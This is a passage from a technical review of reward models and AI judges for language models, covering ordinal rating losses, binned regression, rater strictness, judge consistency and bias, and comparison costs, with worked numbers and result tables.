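and the loss is −log of this probability. Suppose there are only three ratings, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the chosen response and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 for the rejected one. The chosen response wins with probability 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.6 × (0.3 + 0.4), or 0.51, and the loss is 0.67. The rejected response wins with probability 0.16, and the other 0.33 is a tie, which the loss counts against the model.

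Bradley-Terry is a special case of the continuous version of this model, in which quality can be any number. If the difference between the two responses' random qualities follows a logistic distribution with mean r_c − r_r and scale 1, the probability that the difference is above zero is σ(r_c − r_r), the Bradley-Terry formula. A model with nine fixed ratings can't reproduce this exactly because its scores are bounded and can tie.

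Unlike the threshold model, this one can represent response B by giving the ratings 1 and 5 a probability of one half each. Responses A and B both still average 3, so best-of-n would score them equally unless the developer also used the spread. The paper proposes subtracting a penalty for uncertainty, such as a multiple of the variance. With a multiplier of 0.25, B's variance of 4 would lower its reward from 3 to 2, while A's reward would stay at 3.

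Training on preferences may not produce the right distribution over ratings. The loss depends only on which response gets the higher rating, so a 3 against a 1 gives the same loss as a 9 against a 7. Comparing the predicted probabilities with several people's ratings of the same response would test this directly.

To tie the ratings to absolute quality, the researchers labeled each response "good", "normal" or "bad". If the chosen response is good and the rejected one is bad, a simple version of the method rewards the model for placing the good response's probability within ratings 7 to 9 and the bad response's within 1 to 3. This doesn't favor a 9 over a 7 for the good response, so the final version, which the paper calls Region Flooding Tuning, enlarges the permitted region to restore that incentive.

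### The gain over Bradley-Terry on the same model

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on about 130,000 samples, mostly from two public datasets, Skywork Reward Preference and UltraFeedback. The paper's main reported gain, 2.9% to 7.4%, is over previously published reward models, most of which used different language models and training data. When the researchers changed only the 32-billion-parameter model's loss to Bradley-Terry, it did 1.1% to 2.1% worse across the benchmarks.

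A smaller experiment on role-play conversations also included the quality labels. The table gives the average of four accuracy measures on 500 test questions for the 7-billion-parameter model. The paper calls the third method "margin", but its formula is that of the scaled loss, with weights taken from the quality labels.

| Training method | Quality labels used | Role-play data | Role-play and general data |
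|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | No | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Nine-rating model | No | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | Yes | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| Nine-rating model with Region Flooding Tuning | Yes | 65.4 | 70.2 |

The nine-rating model scored 0.8 to 2.3 points higher than the other method whenever both used the same kind of labels. Differences this small are uncertain with 500 questions. Six human experts labeled the role-play data, and the researchers kept a label only if at least two experts agreed on it. GPT-4o labeled the general data, with manual checks where answers could be verified. Adding the GPT-4o labels slightly lowered the overall benchmark score for three of the four model sizes, which the researchers attribute to labeling errors.

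Ranking accuracy fell by between 8.7% and 17.5% when each response was scored by its single most likely rating instead of the average over the full distribution of ratings, mainly because so many responses tied.

The quality labels also made the scores easier to interpret. Experts picked 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad responses, and the model trained with the labels mostly scored the good ones from 7 to 9 and the bad ones from 1 to 3. The model trained without the labels generally scored good responses above 5 and bad ones below 5. Clearly good and clearly bad responses are easy to tell apart, so the test gives little evidence of whether a 5 differs reliably from a 6.

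### Why bins can train better than a number

Predicting categories can help even when the target is a precise number. The main evidence comes from value functions, which predict how much reward an agent will collect. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) replaced squared error with classification over evenly spaced bins. The model gives each bin a probability, and its prediction is the average of the bin centers, weighted by those probabilities.

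Their best method, HL-Gauss, spreads each target over neighbouring bins using a normal curve. If the bins are the ratings 1 to 5 and the curve has a standard deviation of 0.75, a target of 3.2 becomes probabilities of about 1%, 16%, 48%, 30% and 4%. Training minimises the cross-entropy, −Σ p_i log q_i, where p_i is the target probability for bin i and q_i is the model's prediction. Spreading the target trains the model to treat 3 and 4 as neighbours, which plain classification does not do.

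HL-Gauss did about 30% better than squared error on Atari games with one type of large network, 40% better on the word game Wordle and 67% better on simulated robot tasks. But dividing each target between the two nearest bins, so that 3.2 becomes 80% for 3 and 20% for 4, did worse than squared error on Atari.

One possible reason for the gains is that unusual labels push the model less. If a regression model predicts 4.5, a rating of 1 pushes the prediction seven times as hard as a rating of 4, because the push is proportional to the error. With cross-entropy, the push on each bin's output is the difference between the predicted and target probabilities, which can't exceed 1. Farebrother and colleagues found evidence that noise matters: HL-Gauss lost less performance than squared error when they added random noise to the rewards, and the two methods did about equally well when they removed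 a source of randomness from the Atari games. Keeping the bins but training their average with squared error brought no gain, so the benefit depended on the cross-entropy loss.

Human ratings are noisy too, so reward models might benefit in the same way. However, value functions train on targets that change as the agent learns, while human ratings stay fixed.

Later tests on reward models have given mixed results, and they compare slightly different things. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) trained models that score each step of a solution. Regression beat classification on every benchmark when the labels had three levels, but the classifier had merged "neutral" with "positive" and so trained on less information. With two levels, the results were nearly identical, with classification slightly ahead. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) found that regression gave worse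 best-of-n results on mathematics problems than training on whole solutions auto-regressively, one token after another. The regression version split each solution into separate training examples, which may explain the difference. *Seer* (2026) adopted HL-Gauss with 201 bins for a model that guides a research agent's search.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of using bins when training on human ratings. That would require training the same language model twice on the same ratings, once with squared error and once with cross-entropy over the rating steps.

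### Raters with different cut points

Using the same cut points for every rater corrects for uneven steps between ratings, but not for some raters being stricter or more lenient than others. In the threshold model, a rater who is one unit more lenient than average rates each response as if s were 1 higher, which is equivalent to moving all of that rater's cut points down by 1. With the cut points used earlier, a response with a score of 1.5 has an 18% chance of getting a 5 from an average rater, 38% from a rater one unit more lenient, and 8% from a rater one unit stricter.

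A model with shared cut points treats these differences between raters as noise. If strict and lenient raters label different prompts, the model attributes the strict raters' lower ratings to lower quality, as regression does. In a graded comparison, a rater's overall strictness cancels out, but some raters may still say "much better" more readily than others, and shared cut points don't correct for that. The nine-rating model, which has no cut points, also doesn't account for who supplied each label.

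Afsharrad and colleagues report that their method is robust to "systematic shift noise", which is meant to represent annotators who consistently misjudge the strength of a preference. But the experiment moved each label up or down at random, so the shifts largely averaged out. Such an annotator would shift labels in the same direction every time. A more realistic test would divide the training pairs among simulated annotators and give each one a fixed shift.

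The natural remedy is to give each rater j a separate set of cut points:

P(rater j gives at most k) = σ(ζ_jk − s)

This corrects for offsets, differences in scale width and uneven steps together. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) similarly models ordered labels while accounting for each annotator's expertise. On two datasets of search-result relevance from Mechanical Turk, its model recovered the true labels at least as well as existing models and coped better with careless annotators than simple baselines did. The model estimates labels for items that people have already rated, and the paper leaves combining it with a ranking model to future work. Giving labels less weight helps when a rater is careless, but labels from a strict, careful rater need to be shifted instead.

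Estimating separate cut points for each rater requires a lot of data from each one. On a five-point scale, 1,000 annotators would need 4,000 cut points. HelpSteer2 has roughly 64 sets of ratings per annotator, but someone who gave the lowest rating only once or twice would still provide almost no information about where their lowest cut point belongs. Developers could reduce the problem by pulling each person's cut points towards the average, or by estimating only one offset per person.

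Raters also have to rate some of the same responses. If only one person rates the medical answers, we can't tell from the data whether low ratings mean that the rater is strict or that the answers are bad. HelpSteer2's repeated ratings provide this overlap, but a project that otherwise collects one rating per response would have to assign some responses to several raters.

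## Absolute scores given by AI judges

An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares responses in place of a person. If one model scores everything, there are no differences in strictness between raters. Scores can still vary between runs, because language models normally pick each token at random from a set of probabilities. The temperature setting controls how often they pick less likely tokens. Unless it is zero, a judge can give the same response a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next.

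### Early results with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Early tests suggested that AI judges, like people, compare better than they score. Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, used GPT-3.5-Turbo to select good training text for language models. They ranked ten documents by writing style themselves, then had the model score each one from 1 to 10 and compare all 45 pairs. Kendall's tau with their own ranking was 0.79 for the comparisons and 0.61 for the scores. If no scores tied, the scores disagreed with their ranking on about four more of the 45 pairs than the comparisons did. Tau also varied more over three runs for the scores, with a standard deviation of 0.06, compared with 0.01 for the comparisons.

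In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in ten Indian languages. GPT-4 and human annotators judged the same 21,690 comparisons and scored the same 2,880 responses for language, task quality and made-up content. The table gives Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters.

| Agreement | Comparisons | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Among people | 0.54 | 0.49 |
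| Between GPT-4 and people | 0.49 | 0.31 |

People agreed with one another nearly as well when they scored responses as when they compared them, so scoring was much harder for GPT-4 than for people. GPT-4 gave higher scores than people did and missed made-up content, and running it again wouldn't fix such errors.

### Repeating the same score

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, measured how much a judge's scores for the same response vary between runs. They took 5,000 prompts with two responses each and had 12 judge models score every response ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The most consistent judges, with about 70 billion parameters, gave a response its most common score 70% to 80% of the time, compared with 40% to 50% for the least consistent, which had 7 or 8 billion.

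Judges are more consistent on narrower tasks. Checking a list of facts, for example, leaves less room for doubt than rating overall quality. For *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark that asks models for lists of facts, GPT-OSS-120B scored 9,045 answers from each of three models, five times per answer. Between 86% and 90% of answers got the same score every time, so at least 89% of single scores matched the most common score for that answer. The temperature was again 0.7, which suggests that the difference in consistency comes from the task or the judge.

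Best-of-n can be unreliable even when a judge's scores are fairly steady. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a judge scored eight versions of each of 39 tables three times. All three scores matched for 68.6% of the versions, though the largest gap was 25 points. The same version or versions scored highest in all three runs for only 41% of the tables. If each version has a 68.6% chance of keeping its score, and the changes are independent, all eight keep their scores only 5% of the time. When the versions are close in quality, one changed score can change which one scores highest.

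Average scores are much more reliable than individual scores, as they were in machine translation. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o Mini score 200 items per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. These intervals are narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but about as wide as the typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking.

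### Crowding near the top

The judges that Girrbach and colleagues tested also rated most responses highly. On a scale of 1 to 10, two of the largest judges gave even the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8. Many pairs therefore had two responses with the same score. The next table shows how often each judge's scores agreed with GPT-4's preference, reversed it, or tied.

| Judge | 1–5: agreed | 1–5: tied | 1–5: reversed | 1–10: agreed | 1–10: tied | 1–10: reversed |
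|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| Selene 70B | 50.0% | 43.8% | 6.2% | 56.4% | 34.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% | 38.9% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

A finer scale broke many of the ties, but this only helps if the judge can tell the responses apart. Llama's extra decisions agreed with GPT-4's preferences more than twice as often as they reversed them. InternLM's extra decisions split almost evenly, so they were little better than guesses.

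Girrbach and colleagues reduce noise and ties by replacing the sampled score with an average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, as in the nine-rating model described earlier. Suppose a judge gives one response a 40% chance of a 7 and a 60% chance of an 8, and gives another a 30% chance of a 7 and a 70% chance of an 8. Sampled scores would often tie or come out in the wrong order, but the weighted scores are 7.6 and 7.7 on every run. In tests against known preferences, weighted scores raised average accuracy by up to 5 percentage points over ordinary 10-point scores with ties broken at random. Prometheus, a model trained specifically as a judge, failed because it didn't follow the new prompts.

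The method requires access to the probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide. It also doesn't remove all the noise from a judge that writes an assessment before scoring, because the final probabilities depend on that assessment, which can differ from run to run.

### Changing the prompt or the scale

A judge's scores depend on how the developer asks for them. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared several scales on six benchmarks. Judges' scores agreed best with people's on a scale of 0 to 5 and worst on 0 to 10. This is consistent with the results above, in which ten steps gave fewer ties, because a longer scale can help a judge order two responses while making its scores match people's less closely.

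The wording of the prompt also affects scores, by an amount that depends on the task. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) measured how much scores changed with the wording and treated a value of 0.10 or less as consistent. Gemini 2.5 had values between 0.03 and 0.29 on text tasks, but above 1.0 on every image task. All the other judges tested were also highly sensitive to wording on the image tasks.

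Changing the prompt, scale or judge model partway through a project is therefore like changing raters. The new scores may be consistently higher or lower, so a filter with a cutoff of 3.5 may keep a different share of the responses. A developer can rescore the old responses with the new setup, which costs far less than having human annotators rescore them.

### Comparisons by AI judges are inconsistent too

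Many AI judges change their choice when the two responses swap places. *Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on pairs of edited images. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, gives the accuracy on pairs where the judge made the same choice in both orders.

| Judge | Same choice in both orders | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, same choice both times |
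|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.9% | 62.0% | 71% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.3% | 51.4% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 74.6% | 65.8% | 71% |

Random choices would agree across the two orders in 50% of pairs, so Qwen3.5-9B was slightly less consistent than chance. A developer can test both orders and discard the pairs with contradictory verdicts, but this doubles the number of calls. Order had less effect in the Indian-language study, where GPT-4 kept its verdict more than 90% of the time after a swap. The responses in that study came from models of very different quality, so many of the pairs were probably easy to judge.

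In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) repeated each comparison 50 times on 29 questions, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini as judges. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict. This disagreement was concentrated in a minority of questions. The median rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but the rate exceeded 20% on more than a quarter of the questions. On average, a majority vote needed 11 comparisons to match the result of all 50 with 95% probability. In a test with ten questions and two judges, rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict in 25% of cases.

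These judges usually picked a winner even though their average scores for the two sets of responses differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. Yagubyan takes this as a sign that forced choices exaggerate differences. But both sets averaged above 9, which left little room for a gap. The significance test also checked only whether one set scored higher overall, so it could miss real differences in opposite directions on individual questions. The comparisons may therefore have picked up real differences that the scores were too coarse to show.

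### When style misleads the judge

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily irrelevant features change pairwise and pointwise judgments. It used four open models as judges, two with 3 billion parameters and two with 70 billion or more. Each judge compared pairs of answers to MT-Bench questions in both orders, and also gave each answer a probability-weighted score from 1 to 7. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions not to change its facts. The paper counted a flip when the judge then preferred the rewritten answer.

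Comparisons flipped in about 35% of cases and scores in about 9%. Larger judges did no better on average. Their comparisons flipped in 37.8% and 32.3% of cases, compared with 32.8% and 38.0% for the small models.

A low flip rate isn't always a good sign, because a judge that gave every answer a 6 would never flip. When two responses followed the same formatting instructions equally well, their absolute scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, while judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of pairwise comparisons. Those ties were correct because the responses were designed to be equally good, but tied scores could also hide real differences.

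Tripathi and colleagues addressed this with responses that broke one, two or three of the instructions. Before any rewriting, judges using either format could identify the response that followed every instruction, especially when the other broke several. Rewriting the worse response to sound more assertive made comparisons much less accurate when it broke one or two instructions, but hardly affected the scores. This is better evidence for scoring than the flip rates, because the judges had to detect a real difference between the responses. However, formatting rules are easy to check one by one, so the result may not hold for qualities such as clarity or tact.

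Their judges' comparisons also contradicted one another. With answers from UltraFeedback, preferences were intransitive in 10.8% of cases for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 7.6% for a 70-billion-parameter one. Absolute scores may have other faults, but they can't rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

### PaTaRM: learning to score from preferences

Developers can also train a language model to write an assessment and then give a score. Liu and colleagues call this a generative reward model. They report that generative models typically outperform single-output models built on the same language model on some reasoning tasks, particularly when choosing among several answers.

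Training such a model to score one response at a time seems to require ratings, but Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *PaTaRM*, do it with preference pairs. For each response separately, the model writes criteria, some general and some specific to the prompt, then assesses the response against them and gives a score. It does this several times per response. Reinforcement learning then rewards a run on the chosen response according to

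R = f(s − m_r) if s > m_r, and 0 otherwise

where s is the run's score and m_r is the average score of the rejected response. The function f sets the size of the reward. A run on the rejected response earns a reward if its score is below the chosen response's average.

Suppose the model scores each response four times. The chosen response gets 8, 7, 6 and 9, an average of 7.5, and the rejected response gets 5, 7, 8 and 6, an average of 6.5. The run that gave the chosen response a 6 gets no reward, and neither does the run that gave the rejected response an 8. The other six runs get a reward, so the model learns to write assessments more like those.

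Adding 1 to all eight scores would leave every reward unchanged, so the overall level of PaTaRM's scores for each prompt is undetermined, as it is with Bradley-Terry scores. The written criteria may help keep that level steady.

Jian and colleagues trained PaTaRM and Bradley-Terry models on the same preference data. The table also includes the original language models, which they prompted to judge without further training.

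| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 78.1 | 71.0 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, Bradley-Terry | 86.3 | 70.3 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, PaTaRM | 84.3 | 78.7 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 81.9 | 73.2 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, Bradley-Terry | 89.9 | 70.9 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, PaTaRM | 87.2 | 80.3 | 73.0 |

Bradley-Terry did better on RewardBench, and PaTaRM did better on RM-Bench, which varies the style of the responses. Jian and colleagues also used each model to choose the best of eight answers. PaTaRM's choices scored higher in 18 of 20 comparisons, though many of the gaps were small. With answers from Qwen3-4B, a weak model, the win rate on AlpacaEval was 14.2% for a random choice, 14.7% for Bradley-Terry and 20.0% for the 8-billion-parameter PaTaRM. With answers from the stronger GPT-4o-mini, both reward models reached 59.9%.

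These results don't isolate the effect of the scoring format. PaTaRM had an extra stage of supervised training and writes out an assessment, while the Bradley-Terry model outputs a number directly. The prompted models already beat the Bradley-Terry models on RM-Bench, so part of PaTaRM's lead probably comes from keeping the language model's ability to reason in writing.

### Combining ratings and preferences for images

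Bai and colleagues trained a similar model, the Thinking Reward Model, to score generated and edited images from 0 to 10. It writes a list of yes-or-no criteria for the image, answers each one, summarises the answers and gives a score. Unlike PaTaRM, it learned from absolute scores first. A teacher model produced the criteria and scores for about 48,000 training examples, and human experts reviewed and adjusted them. Crowding was again a problem, because a single teacher's scores barely separated generated images of similar quality, so the researchers used other models to calibrate the scores.

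The second stage used about 4,000 preference pairs. At first, the researchers rewarded each run with a Bradley-Terry probability. Like the Bradley-Terry loss, this reward keeps improving as the gap between scores widens, even when the order is already right, and it pushed scores towards the ends of the scale.

Their replacement gives a run a reward of 1 if its score is on the correct side of the other image's average by more than a set margin, and 0 otherwise. Widening the gap beyond that margin adds no reward, so training puts less pressure on the scores to move away from the level learned in the first stage. PaTaRM's rule is almost the same if f is constant, but an f that keeps growing with the gap could cause the same polarization.

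The next table gives accuracy on two sets of image-generation preferences, with a tie counted as half right.

| Training | GenAI-T2I | MMRB2-T2I |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | 53.5% |
| Scores and criteria | 67.7% | 62.8% |
| Scores and criteria, then preferences | 68.4% | 63.9% |

Training also cut the share of ties from 40.9% to 12.2% on the first set and from 56.6% to 20.7% on the second. About nine-tenths of the gain in accuracy came from the stage with absolute scores. That stage had 12 times as many examples and also taught the model to write criteria, so we can't conclude that a score is more informative than a preference. But the scores were consistent enough to learn from.

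### The cost of judging 16 responses

Reinforcement learning often involves sampling a group of responses to each prompt and rewarding the better ones. Scoring G responses takes G calls to the judge, while comparing every pair takes G(G − 1)/2. For 16 responses, that gives the 16 and 120 calls mentioned earlier. Showing the judge each pair in both orders doubles the 120 calls to 240. Each comparison also involves reading two responses, so even with one order per pair, the judge reads 240 responses, 15 times as many as when it scores.

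A developer could use the same call budget to score each response several times. Seven scores for each of the 16 responses take 112 calls, and averaging them reduces independent noise by a factor of √7, or about 2.6. Comparing every pair is worthwhile only if it outperforms these averages, which is harder than outperforming single scores. In Wettig and colleagues' test, comparisons outperformed scores, but the comparisons took 45 calls and the scores took ten.

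Other ways of comparing responses need fewer calls. Comparing each response with one fixed reference takes 16 calls, but Bai and colleagues point out that the rewards then depend on the choice of reference. A knockout tournament finds a winner in 15 comparisons, but one wrong verdict can eliminate the best response, and it doesn't produce a full ranking.

Written assessments add computation to every call. If each takes 300 tokens, scoring 16 responses requires 4,800 tokens and comparing all 120 pairs requires 36,000. A Bradley-Terry or regression model avoids this extra computation because it generates no text. Liu and colleagues suggest lightweight or cascaded checks when developers have many responses to score. Developers can also save time by scoring finished responses while the next batch is being generated. With ten batches that each take 20 seconds to generate and 10 to score, this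 reduces the total from 300 seconds to 210.

### Stability and validity

Averaging repeated scores or setting the temperature to zero makes a judge more stable, but it doesn't correct a bias that is the same on every run. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1, and the judge's scores add independent variances of 0.5 from bias towards features such as length and 0.25 from random noise. Two runs then correlate at 1.5 / 1.75, or 0.86, which looks reliable. But a single score correlates with true quality at only 1 / √1.75, or 0.76, and averaging more runs can't raise this above 1 / √1.5, or 0.82.

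Stability and validity therefore need separate tests. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had two small judge models score each response three times from 0 to 100, and separately measured how often the scores repeated and how well they matched human ratings. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise separates accuracy from sensitivity to response order, response length and how finely the scale is divided. Agreement between two judge models, like agreement between two people, doesn't establish validity.

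Developers usually check an AI judge's validity against human ratings, which are themselves inconsistent. In HelpSteer2's initial collection, the average of three helpfulness ratings had an estimated reliability of 0.72. Even a judge that scored true helpfulness perfectly would correlate with those averages at only √0.72, or about 0.85. If the correlation is lower than that, the developer has to work out how much of the shortfall comes from the judge and how much from the human raters.
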